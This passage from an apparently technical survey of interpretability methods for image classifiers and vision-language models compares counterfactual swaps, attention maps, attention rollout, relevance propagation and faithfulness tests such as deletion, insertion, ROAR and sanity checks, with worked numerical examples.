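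m(i, j) = exp(u_i · u′_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · u′_k / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the closest match dominates. At each step, the program chooses the swap that maximizes

log p_rival + λ log m(i, j)

with λ = 0.4. The classifier's own vectors worked badly for the matching, since it had learned to separate different kinds of beak instead of grouping all beaks together.

They also let the program take cells from several photographs of the rival species, because the relevant part may not be visible in a single photograph. The table shows the effect of each change on the bird photographs.

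| Version | Swaps with the same part | Average swaps needed |
|---|---|---|
| original method | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| with matching | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| with several rival photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| with both | 36.0% | 3.8 |

The percentages probably understate how often the parts matched. The labels mark only one point on each part, so two cells can both show a wing without both containing its label.

Matching increased the number of swaps needed, whether there was one rival photograph or several, so the swaps that changed this classifier's output most efficiently were often not the ones that make sense to people. Vandenhende and colleagues consider their explanations faithful because they still score every altered feature map with the original classifier. Each swap has the effect they report, but the second network helps determine which swaps a reader sees. If replacing a head with legs would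 change the classifier's prediction, an engineer would want to know, but the matching term makes that swap less likely to appear.

Matching parts is easier to defend when the purpose is teaching. Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 people to learn 155 pairs of species from the first swap, with the rest of each photograph blurred. On random photographs, the learners' test accuracy was 80.5% with the new method's swaps and 76.7% with the original method's. On photographs chosen because the new method matched parts better there, it was 82.1% and 64.3%. The larger gap shows that mismatched parts can confuse learners, but the choice of photographs exaggerates how often this would happen.

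*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) uses swaps to explain mistakes. The program replaces the most important cell of a misclassified photograph with a similar cell from one of 20 correctly classified photographs, and repeats this until the label is right. When a network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner, the explanation linked the wrong label to the head and the right one to the feet. The program measures importance only by the drop in the prediction when it dims one location, although the paper describes this measure as an approximate Shapley value. The measure can therefore miss redundant evidence, as single-patch occlusion does.

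### A feature map that no photograph produces

The program makes a swap by splicing feature maps. It never gives the network a picture with a beak pasted in from another photograph, although that is what a swap looks like. In VGG-16, each cell's receptive field is 212 pixels wide on a photograph of 224 pixels, so a swap can put a cell with information about one whole bird and its branch among cells that describe a different bird on a different branch. There may be no photograph that would produce this combination. As with black squares, the network's response may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs. Running the network on the pasted picture as well would be a useful check, although visible seams could also affect the result.

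The number of swaps also depends on the layer at which the program divides the network. When Vandenhende and colleagues used an earlier layer of ResNet-50, the average fell from 8.0 to 3.2. A small number of swaps can therefore indicate that the network represents two species similarly only if the counts being compared come from the same layer.

The explanation also depends on the choice of rival. Goyal and colleagues found that the first swap replaced the same cell of the original photograph 78% of the time across different photographs of one rival species, and 42% of the time across different rival species. The explanation should change with the rival species, as it does for Berg and Belhumeur's pairs, but ideally not with the photograph, so it is worth repeating the search with several photographs of the rival species and reporting the cells that recur.

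### Changing pixels in medical scans

For a scan that a network has labelled healthy, the natural rival is "diseased". Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, look for a small change that would produce that label. They edit the pixels themselves, so the network judges an actual image instead of a spliced feature map. The program works as follows:

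1. It finds the most similar scan that the network labels as diseased.
2. It looks up the pixels that ReX selected to explain that label, using either a sufficient or a complete explanation, and lists their brightness values.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of the other scan's explanation or wherever a doctor chooses.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, a little further each time, until the label changes. If this fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

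The researchers tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all labelled negative by a network. With complete explanations, the program changed the label for 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. It changed the label for 67% of the skin photographs within a distance of 0.48. Image generators and simple pasting succeeded more often on skin when larger changes were allowed, but pasting replaced the whole lesion in some examples.

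Kelly and colleagues object that copying regions, as Goyal and colleagues do, leaves it unclear why a particular change succeeds. Their own method takes every new value from pixels that were enough for a diseased label in another scan. But it sorts these values and discards their arrangement, so it doesn't transfer the shape or texture of a tumour. A new label might mean only that the network responds to brighter pixels in that area. Moving the same pixels by the same amount towards arbitrary values would show whether the values from the other scan matter.

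The images are meant to audit the network, so they do not have to show a realistic tumour. For one brain scan with a tumour that the network had missed, the program found a small change that would have made the network report a tumour. The results depend on how varied the stored scans are, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the images help clinicians.

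## Pointing to evidence with attention

Swapping cells or changing the pixels of a scan takes many runs of a network. Attention weights require no extra runs, because a network with attention computes them while making its prediction. When displayed as a heat map over the photograph, they seem to point to the evidence. Park and colleagues used this idea to build the Pointing and Justification model (PJ-X), which answers a question about a photograph, writes a sentence justifying the answer, and marks the evidence. Their results show that a network can contain two such maps that highlight different regions.

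### Two attention maps in one model

PJ-X starts with the 14 × 14 feature map from ResNet-152. An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, turns the question into a vector. The model then works in two stages:

1. At each location, it multiplies the image vector by the question vector, number by number, and two small layers reduce the result to a single number. A softmax turns the 196 numbers into attention weights, the answering map. The model averages the image vectors with these weights, combines the average with the question again, and picks one of the 3,000 most common answers.
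2. It turns the chosen answer into a vector as well and multiplies the combined image and question vectors by it. A second softmax then gives a second set of weights, the justifying map. Using an average with these weights, the question and the answer, another LSTM writes the justification one word at a time.

The model can also identify which of 397 activities a photograph shows. This task has no question, so Park and colleagues set the question vector to all ones.

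Because the answer is an input to the second stage, the same photograph can produce different justifying maps for different answers. Suppose each image vector has only two numbers, one for vegetables and one for sausages. A plate holds a salad with the vector (3, 0) and a hot dog with the vector (0, 3), and the question is whether the meal is healthy. Let "no" have the vector (0.1, 1) and "yes" the vector (1, 0.1). If the later layers just add up the products, the salad scores 0.3 for "no" and the hot dog scores 3. With only these two locations, the softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.06 and 0.94. For "yes", the weights are reversed. The second stage can therefore justify an answer that the first stage did not predict, and in some tests Park and colleagues supplied the correct answer in place of the predicted one.

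The model learned where to point from correct answers and human-written justifications, without being shown the right locations. If a justification says "pushing a lawn mower", those words are easier to predict from an average that includes the mower's vector, so training raises the weight at the mower's location. For the question-answering task, Park and colleagues first trained the answering stage on a much larger collection, then either froze it or adjusted it further while they trained the second stage. For the activity task, they trained both stages together.

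The justifying map affects the sentence. For photographs that the model had answered correctly, judges rated 38.2% of its sentences about activities at least as good as human ones, compared with 21.4% for a version that wrote without attention. For questions, the figures were 45.1% and 40.1%. But a model can write a fluent sentence using little detail from the photograph. In Park and colleagues' 2016 version, 29.7% of the justifications for questions were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% for activities.

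### How people marked the evidence

To train and test the model, the researchers collected two data sets. VQA-X contains 28,180 photographs, 32,886 questions about them with answers, and 41,817 written justifications. For this set, the researchers avoided questions such as "What color is the banana?", since it is hard to explain why something is yellow. They preferred questions that only someone aged nine or older could answer, and pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. ACT-X contains 18,030 images from YouTube videos, each image with three justifications. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..." in at least ten words, without naming the activity.

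For the pointing tests, annotators saw the whole photograph with the correct answer or activity and outlined the regions that most prominently justified it. Park and colleagues collected 6,000 of these annotations for each data set and used them only for validation and testing.

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) had already introduced such a data set, VQA-HAT (human attention), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. It has maps for about 60,000 pairs of questions and images. Subjects saw a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it by rubbing them with the mouse. Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task, then asked other people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened photographs.

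| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| blurred photograph and question | 75.2% |
| blurred photograph, question and answer | 78.7% |
| blurred and original photographs, question and answer | 71.2% |
| (second group saw the original photograph) | 80.0% |

In the second version, subjects had to sharpen as little of the image as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. The regions they sharpened are therefore close to a small sufficient set, though they are sufficient for a person rather than a network.

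Park and colleagues objected that searching for evidence is different from pointing to it. Someone looking for the name of a restaurant in a blurred street photograph may sharpen several other buildings before finding the right one, and those irrelevant regions stay in the map. Annotators who see the sharp photograph from the start don't need to search, and their outlines can follow the objects more closely. Park and colleagues gave two examples, which can't show how common the problem is. VQA-HAT also has an advantage, because the second group tested whether the marked regions were enough to answer the question, whereas an outline in VQA-X shows only what an annotator thought would justify the answer.

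### Which map agrees with people

The researchers compared the model's maps with the outlines using the earth mover's distance and rank correlation. The earth mover's distance, which EMD-Corr also uses, is measured here in cells between a map's weight and the marked regions. If all the weight lies three cells away from the only marked cell, the distance is 3. The rank correlation compares the order of the 196 cells from brightest to darkest. It is 1 when the orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the 2018 results.

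| Map | Distance, VQA-X | Distance, ACT-X | Correlation, VQA-X | Correlation, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a random point | 6.71 | 6.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| uniform | 3.60 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| answering map | 2.77 | 4.78 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| justifying map | 2.64 | 2.54 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

For activities, the answering map was further from people's outlines than a uniform map was. This distance measure favors uniform maps, which always have some weight near the right place, and penalizes maps that concentrate their weight elsewhere. But the answering map's correlation with the outlines was only 0.01, so the two were practically unrelated. The justifying map did far better on both measures.

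For questions, the gap was much smaller. In the 2016 results, the answering map was slightly closer to the outlines, with a distance of 4.24 compared with 4.31, although the justifying map still correlated better with them. The two maps resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.46. This may be because a question such as "What is the person holding?" already directs the answering map to the hands, while the model gets no such hint for activities. The answering stage had also trained on many more photographs for questions than for activities.

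A map that is simply bright in the middle would have been a useful baseline. Das and colleagues found that such a map correlated at 0.458 with the human maps in VQA-HAT, probably because people tend to ask about things near the centre. PJ-X's justifying map reached only 0.40 on VQA-HAT, though perhaps not on exactly the same images. Some of PJ-X's agreement with people on ACT-X could therefore come from a bias toward the centre.

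This preference also complicates the comparison between people and other models. Maps from different people had a correlation of 0.623, while the best attention model that Das and colleagues tested reached 0.264. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer reached 0.497. Das and colleagues then removed all the human maps that correlated positively with the central map. The attention model's correlation fell to 0.114 and the gaze-prediction program's fell to −0.063, so most of that program's success had come from favouring the centre.

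The justifying map agreed best with people, probably because it was trained on their sentences, but the model used the answering map to make its decision. When the answering stage was frozen, deleting the second stage would not have changed any answers. The answering map is therefore the better starting point for an engineer who wants to know why the model confused two activities, even though it looks worse. Park and colleagues similarly suggested in 2017 that answering maps can help with debugging but aren't necessarily the best choice for showing evidence that agrees with human justifications.

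### Guessing whether the model was right

Park and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people judge the model. Participants saw a photograph, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer. They then guessed whether the model had answered correctly. It had done so in half of the cases.

| What participants saw | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
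| sentence from the version without attention | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| sentence and justifying map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

These are large improvements, but explanations score better on the test if they reveal the model's answer. In one example, the model mistook a cello player for a guitarist and wrote that she was "strumming a guitar". Anyone who sees this next to the correct answer, "cello", can tell that the model was wrong. Showing participants the model's answer would have made the task trivial. The second stage receives that answer as an input, so its explanation can reveal the answer without any information about how the first stage chose it.

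The benefit of pointing is also hard to isolate. For activities, the sentences alone account for 25 of the 29 points of improvement. The last row adds a map, but its sentences are also better because attention helped the model write them, so the remaining 4 points may not come from the map.

Park and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2018, calling the model's output a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization". A bystander explaining why a driver braked may well be right, but has to infer the reason from the scene and the outcome. The second stage has somewhat better access because it reuses the first stage's combined image and question vectors, but it doesn't receive the answering map.

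### Information from outside the bright area

In 2016, Park and colleagues regarded attention maps as introspective, on the assumption that whatever gets little or no weight has no effect on the model's output. This is roughly true of the vectors in the feature map, provided that those with small weights aren't unusually large. But the corresponding parts of the photograph may still affect the output through other vectors, because the receptive fields in ResNet-152 cover the whole photograph.

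Suppose a photograph has only two locations, skis and snow. After many layers, the vector at the skis consists of 80% information about the skis and 20% about the snow. The vector at the snow is 30% skis and 70% snow. If the attention weights are 0.95 for the skis and 0.05 for the snow, the average contains

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.225

of information about the snow. The heat map would give the snow 5%, less than a quarter of its actual share.

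This matters more in networks that mix information more thoroughly. In Karjauv's tests of ResNet-50, the number of images in which a background cell predicted the object fell only slightly when the object was covered. PJ-X uses a deeper network of the same family, so its maps may be roughly right about location. The same test found much more information about the object in the background cells of Swin and MaxViT, so attention maps for such networks are less reliable.

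Mixing could also explain the strange answering map for activities. The model may have recognized mowing from the lawn rather than the mower, or it may have attended to a patch of lawn whose vector contained information about the mower. Covering the mower in the photograph and leaving the lawn visible could distinguish these explanations. If the answer changes while the bright area stays in place, the model probably relied on the mower.

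### Following attention through a vision transformer

Many vision transformers compute the label from the class token, so the simplest way to look for the patches behind a prediction is to display that token's attention weights in the last layer. Each layer has several heads that compute separate sets of weights, which are usually averaged to give what is called raw attention. Raw attention covers only the last layer, and by then the patch tokens have exchanged information many times.

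Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied this problem in text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They then replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. In the first layer, the class token's attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes. The correlation was close to zero in the middle layers and 0.29 in the last.

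Their solution, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds what a token collects by attention to what the token already contained. Rollout represents this by mixing the attention matrix W, averaged over heads, with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token keeping its own content:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

It then multiplies these matrices across all layers, from the last to the first. The class token's row in the product shows how much of each input patch reaches the token.

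Suppose there are two layers. In the first, the cattail token takes 0.8 of its attention from the shoulder and 0.2 from itself, while the shoulder token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token gives 0.8 to the cattail token and 0.2 to the shoulder token. Raw attention then makes the cattail four times as bright as the shoulder. In rollout, the shoulder has two routes to the class token:

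- directly, with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- through the cattail token, with (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.16

The shoulder gets 0.26 in total. The cattail gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the shoulder is now slightly brighter. (The other 0.5 is what the class token keeps from its own past.)

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each input to the class token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the shoulder gets 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 and the cattail gets 0.40. Computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes attention flow impractical for images with hundreds of patches.

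In the last layer, rollout correlated at 0.71 with the effect of replacing words, and flow at 0.70. For a second model, which judged whether a text was positive or negative, Abnar and Zuidema used gradients for the comparison instead, and no method had a correlation above 0.14. They warn that rollout and flow both make many simplifying assumptions.

Attention rollout uses the attention weights but not the vectors they multiply, and it ignores the small networks between the attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses the word "influence" only for what the rollout matrix contains, not for what happens to the vectors inside the model. Rollout also produces the same map for every class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, it can't show which animal supports the label "cat". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*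 (2026) acknowledges this but still prefers rollout for its purpose, because the attention matrices are part of the transformer's own computation. *GMAR* (2025) keeps the basic method but weights the attention heads using gradients instead of equally.

### Adding relevance to attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class. Their method gives the class in question a relevance of 1 and passes this back through the network. At each step, a unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

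R_j = Σ_i (x_j w_ji / Σ_k x_k w_ki) × R_i

Here x_j is an input, w_ji is its weight in unit i, and the method counts only the positive products. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. Attention steps and skip connections need extra rules to keep the total relevance constant.

In every layer, the method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as the weight increases. It sets negative results to zero, averages over heads, and adds the identity matrix. It then multiplies the matrices from all layers together, as rollout does.

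*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, considers the need for access to the model's internals and careful bookkeeping to be the main limitation of this method. Chefer and colleagues had already removed much of the bookkeeping in a second paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). They replaced the relevance of each attention weight with the weight itself, so each layer needs only

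Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A holds the gradients, ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero.

A single layer shows why the gradient helps. If the class score is Σ a_i v_i, its gradient with respect to the weight a_i is v_i, so the rule gives each location a_i v_i, its actual contribution. A shoulder with a low weight but a high value can therefore appear brighter on the map than a cattail with a high weight and a low value. For another class, the values would be different, and so would the map. With many layers, the rule only approximates these contributions, whereas HiT splits the score exactly. The map also can't show evidence against a class, because a patch that lowers the score gets zero, the same as a patch with no effect.

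Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ViT-Base, a vision transformer, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averaged the model's accuracy over that range. They also measured how well each map overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 images.

| Map | Accuracy, most important pixels masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least important masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
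|---|---|---|---|
| raw attention | 24.0% | 45.6% | 46.4% |
| rollout | 20.1% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| relevance (2020) | 17.0% | 54.2% | 62.0% |
| gradient times attention (2021) | 17.3% | 54.6% | not in this test |

Rollout improves on raw attention by following it through all the layers, but relevance and gradients help even without this step. When Chefer and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the last layer alone, it scored 18.0% and 52.4% in the masking tests, much closer to the full method than to raw attention. They conclude that the full method's advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients. The full method beat rollout by 3 points in one masking test and 1 in the other. Its lead was larger in the overlap test, but maps score well there if they cover the object, whether or not the network used all of it. When they computed the 2020 maps for the correct class instead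 of the predicted one, both masking results improved by about another point. Rollout can't improve this way because it produces the same map for every class.

The simpler rule also works for models that combine images with text. Chefer and colleagues tested it on 10,000 questions with LXMERT, a model that answers questions about photographs. They removed image tokens from the least to the most relevant, and accuracy held up well even after they had removed more than 80%. But the model can get some answers from the question alone, and accuracy didn't fall to zero even with no image tokens. The comparison with other maps is therefore more informative than the accuracy itself, and the new maps did clearly better.

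### Pointing in vision-language models

Today's vision-language models, the successors to LXMERT, usually turn an image into tokens and give them to a language model together with the question. Each word the model writes then has attention weights over the image in every head of every layer. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) found that the border of the image received 1.2 to 1.5 times the attention that an even spread would give it in four models, although the regions people had marked as relevant were mostly elsewhere. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top left corner was the most extreme, at 6.6 times its even share. A heat map of raw attention may therefore be brightest over irrelevant parts of the image.

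One remedy is to display only the attention maps of the heads that help locate things. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies 20 such heads in a model that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. In its examples, the average map of these heads still focused on the right object, while the map of the other heads mostly lost this focus. When the researchers masked the 20 heads, the model drew its box in the wrong place.

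*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested a similar group of 32 "gaze heads" in more detail. The model had to read a letter from the correct part of an image. The researchers found the heads by copying part of a head's computation from one run into another and checking whether the answer changed. They then blocked nearly all access to the image except through the gaze heads. The model still gave the expected letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when 32 random heads had access instead. When the gaze heads read the contents of a different image, the model gave that image's letter in 93.7% of cases.

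These heads were therefore nearly sufficient for reading the letter. But when the researchers blocked only the gaze heads, the model still gave the expected letter in 88.2% of cases, so the heads were rarely necessary. A map of the gaze heads shows only one of the routes by which the letter can reach the answer, just as the beak is only one of the parts by which a classifier can recognize the bird.

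Other researchers train the attention to point to the right place. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) adds a training goal for the attention from the last word of an answer to the image. In one task, the model has to give the coordinates of a red cell in a 24 × 24 grid. In the examples shown, the trained model answers correctly and its attention maps are much clearer. Because the model was trained directly to produce such maps, their clarity alone is weak evidence that its answers depend on them.

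Berger and colleagues instead took the targets from the model's own reasoning. When the model mentions an object, a separate program finds it in the image, and the model earns a reward according to

average attention inside the object's region / highest attention anywhere in the image

They computed this for two heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, chosen because their scores were highest when the model's answers were right. Across 25 tests, the average score rose to 64.3 with the reward, compared with 63.5 for the same training without it.

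A model can earn this reward by changing either its attention or its text so that the two match. To separate these two possibilities, Berger and colleagues gave the model the same fixed texts before and after training. The share of attention inside the mentioned regions stayed at 0.462 in the two rewarded heads and rose only from 0.612 to 0.621 across the whole layer. The model's own texts, however, became about a third shorter and referred to larger regions, so the model had mostly adapted its text to its attention. Better agreement between a sentence and a heat map therefore does not show that the attention has become better at finding the evidence.

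Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, made pointing part of the model's output. When the model wants to point, it generates a special token and compares this token's vector q with a vector k_i for every image token:

s_i = k_i · q / √M

where M is the length of the vectors. This is the same calculation that produces attention weights, but the model selects the highest score instead of computing an average. The selected image token covers 28 × 28 pixels. The model then picks one of the four smaller patches inside it, and finally one of nine positions in that patch, which locates the point to within about 5 pixels. It can also choose an option that means there is nothing more to point to.

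Unlike PJ-X, MolmoPoint learned from points that people had marked. On PointBench, a test of pointing, it scored 70.7%, compared with 68.7% for a similar model that writes coordinates as text and 89.1% for people. The score measures whether the model can find what someone asks for. If it first answers a question and then points to the evidence, the points can't have affected the answer, just as PJ-X's justifying map can't. But Clark and colleagues mention that models can count better by pointing to the objects first, and MolmoPoint feeds each selected location back into the model. Such points may well influence the count, which one could test by moving or deleting a point before the model gives its number.

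## Whether the highlighted patches are the ones the model used

Someone who looks at a heat map will assume that the network's label depends more on the bright patches than on the dark ones. Researchers have devised several ways to test whether it does. The tests rest on different assumptions, so a method can rank first in one and last in another, as attention maps have done.

### Removing and restoring patches in order

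The most common tests are deletion and insertion, which Jeanneret and colleagues used for HiT's heat maps. The program masks the brightest patches first, or reveals them first on a blank image, and the score is the area under the curve of class probabilities:

deletion = ∫ p_c(x without its brightest share f) df

insertion = ∫ p_c(only the brightest share f of x) df

where f runs from 0 to 1. A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability collapses early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

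Suppose a photograph of a red-winged blackbird has four patches. Map A ranks them shoulder, head, cattail, sky, and map B ranks them in reverse.

| Patches masked | None | One | Two | Three | All | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.675 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area for map A is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. The numbers in brackets are the average probabilities of the four steps. Map A's insertion score is 0.675, the same as map B's deletion score, because revealing patches in A's order produces the same images as masking them in B's order, in reverse order.

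A map can do well on one score and badly on the other when the evidence is redundant. Suppose the classifier that recognizes a bird from either its beak or its wing is also given two patches that don't matter. A map that ranks the beak and wing first gets 0.825 for insertion and 0.375 for deletion. A map that ranks the beak first and the wing last gets 0.80 for both. The second map is almost as good at insertion, because the beak alone is sufficient, but far worse at deletion, because the classifier can still recognize the bird until the wing is removed.

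Both scores use only the order in which a map ranks the patches, so they don't show whether the map gives the shoulder 90% of the importance or 30%. They also depend on how confident the network is. If a second network produced half of map A's probabilities at every step, its deletion score would be 0.15 instead of 0.30, even though the map ranks the patches equally well. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rescale each curve by its highest and lowest values when they compare networks. Both networks in this example would then score 0.25.

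*Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranks heat-map methods using nine fills and concludes that deletion depends too much on the fill to be reliable, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Insertion was more stable, though less so for the transformer.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* gives an example from chip manufacturing, where networks classify patterns of defects on silicon wafers. When the researchers set the removed pixels to zero, attention rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.221, well ahead of Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18 at 0.486. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout scored 0.693 and Grad-CAM 0.559. They suggest that a blurred defect may still be recognizable, which would penalize a map for locating the defect precisely. (The two methods ran on different networks, and the researchers didn't rescale the curves,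 so the scores don't compare the methods alone.)

### Why masking methods have an advantage

RISE builds its map from the class probabilities of randomly masked images, and the deletion test records the same probability under other masks. If the network reacts oddly to black squares, RISE will highlight the patches where a black square disrupts it most and will score well on the test, even if those patches had little to do with the label of the untouched photograph. Methods that use only gradients or attention weights don't run the network on masked images, so their maps can't draw on this reaction. In the extreme case, a program could try every possible order of patches and return the one with the lowest deletion score, which no other method could beat.

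The wafer results fit this account. RISE had deletion scores of 0.091 to 0.130 on four networks, while the methods the researchers considered natural for each network scored 0.221 to 0.544. But unfamiliar black squares probably weren't the main reason for the gap, because zero is also the background value in a wafer map. RISE may have found the defects more accurately.

The advantage also doesn't always hold. The researchers repeated the test with photographs of products and materials, such as transistors and leather, that a network had to label good or defective. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM at deletion on all three networks for which they used Grad-CAM. On the ResNet-18, for example, RISE scored 0.886 and Grad-CAM scored 0.413. Finer masks didn't help.

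The scores for another of these networks, DenseNet121, suggest a reason. RISE's map had a deletion score of 0.938 and an insertion score of 0.937. The network must have labelled most partly blank images "defective" whether pixels were being deleted or inserted, perhaps because a black area looks like a defect. If nearly all random masks leave the probability high, averaging over them shows little about which patch mattered. So a masking method has an advantage in a masking test only if its masks change the output in an informative way.

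### Retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that avoids unfamiliar images. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained information about the labels.

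However, the maps explain the original network's predictions, while the test measures the new network's accuracy. Suppose the original network recognized red-winged blackbirds only by the cattails, and a map correctly highlighted the cattails. A new network trained without them could learn to use the red shoulder and be just as accurate. The faithful map would then fail the test. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as it may have in Carter and colleagues' retraining experiment, and this would make a good map look worse.

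ROAR therefore measures something closer to the first sense of evidence, which is how much a patch reveals about the class across a data set. It also requires a lot of training. Testing five methods with five different shares of removed pixels takes 25 rounds of training, and repeating each round with a different random start adds more.

### Randomizing the weights

A heat map can look sensible without depending on what the network learned. An edge detector, for example, highlights the bird's outline in any photograph of a bird, and many people would accept the result as an explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared each new map with the original. If the map barely changes, it can't explain what the network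 learned in training.

Jeanneret and colleagues applied this check to HiT, their transformer with separate patches. After they randomized the final classification layer, the correlation between the new and original maps was below 0.5, and it stayed low as they randomized further layers.

Attention rollout can't pass the first step of this check because it doesn't use the final layer, which turns the class token into logits. Randomizing that layer scrambles the predicted labels but leaves every attention weight unchanged, so the map stays the same.

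Passing the check is only weak evidence for a method, because a noise pattern computed from the weights would also change when the weights change.

### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a heat map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Like the comparison of PJ-X's maps with human outlines, this measures agreement with people, not faithfulness. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses masking tests to measure faithfulness and, separately, records of where people looked to measure agreement.

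The game is also easy to score well in. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so even a random pixel scored a hit 61% of the time, and a map that is always brightest in the middle would do better.

They therefore also measured what share of a map's total brightness fell inside the exact outline of the object. Grad-CAM on Swin-B, a transformer that keeps a spatial feature map, scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game, but only 51% of its brightness was on the object. A random map would have put 18% there. None of the six methods they tested this way exceeded 60% on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

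### Birds with removable parts

Masking part of a photograph always replaces it with something else, such as a black square. In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the birds with a computer. Their 50,500 images show 50 invented species with five parts each: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can redraw a bird without its beak, so nothing has to cover the beak. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one can't turn a bird into a different species.

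The images come with exact outlines of the parts, so one can compare the importance a heat map gives each part with the effect of removing that part. Suppose a classifier's score falls by 4 when the beak is missing and by 1 when the tail is missing. A map that makes the tail brighter than the beak is wrong about this classifier, even if it looks right to a birdwatcher. Five parts have only 32 combinations, so one can also account for redundant evidence by testing them all and computing exact Shapley values.

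The birds are cartoons, so a method that does well on them may still fail on a network trained on photographs, where the evidence doesn't come in five separate parts. Hesse and colleagues also report that networks learned to ignore distractions in the images, so the data set is probably not a good test of whether a map can show that a network relies on the background.

### Attention weight and contribution

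The same tests apply to attention maps, which show weights rather than contributions. The two can differ even more than they did for the cattail and the shoulder. Suppose a class score is a weighted average over three locations, with attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The vectors at these locations add 0, 3 and 1 to the score per unit of weight. The last column gives the score after the program drops a token.

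| Location | Attention weight | Added per unit of weight | Contribution | Score without this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.7 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.33 |
| second | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

The full score is 0.7. An attention map would show the first location as by far the brightest, although it adds nothing to the score. Nearly all of it comes from the second location, which is less than a third as bright.

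As in the HiT example, removing a patch gives yet another result. Removing the first token, which is the brightest patch, more than triples the score, so that patch had been lowering it.

HiT can be used to test how much this matters in a trained network, because its own map shows the contributions. Jeanneret and colleagues also computed a map for the same network from the attention weights alone, using an adapted version of rollout. On ImageNet, with blank fill, the contributions had an insertion score of 0.57, Grad-CAM 0.49 and the attention weights 0.40. Mixing between patches can't explain the difference between the contribution and attention maps, because HiT's patch tokens don't exchange information.

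With blur as the fill, the scores were 0.58, 0.45 and 0.53. With either fill, the attention weights also came last in both tests on photographs of dogs and aircraft. The gaps on aircraft were small. For example, the contributions scored 0.59 and the weights 0.55 in the blurred insertion test.

Jeanneret and colleagues also compared HiT with ProtoPFormer, the transformer version of ProtoPNet, and report that HiT's maps were more faithful on birds. But for ProtoPFormer they used the rollout map that it uses to filter out irrelevant tokens. The result is therefore further evidence about attention, but it is little evidence about ProtoPFormer's prototype matches.

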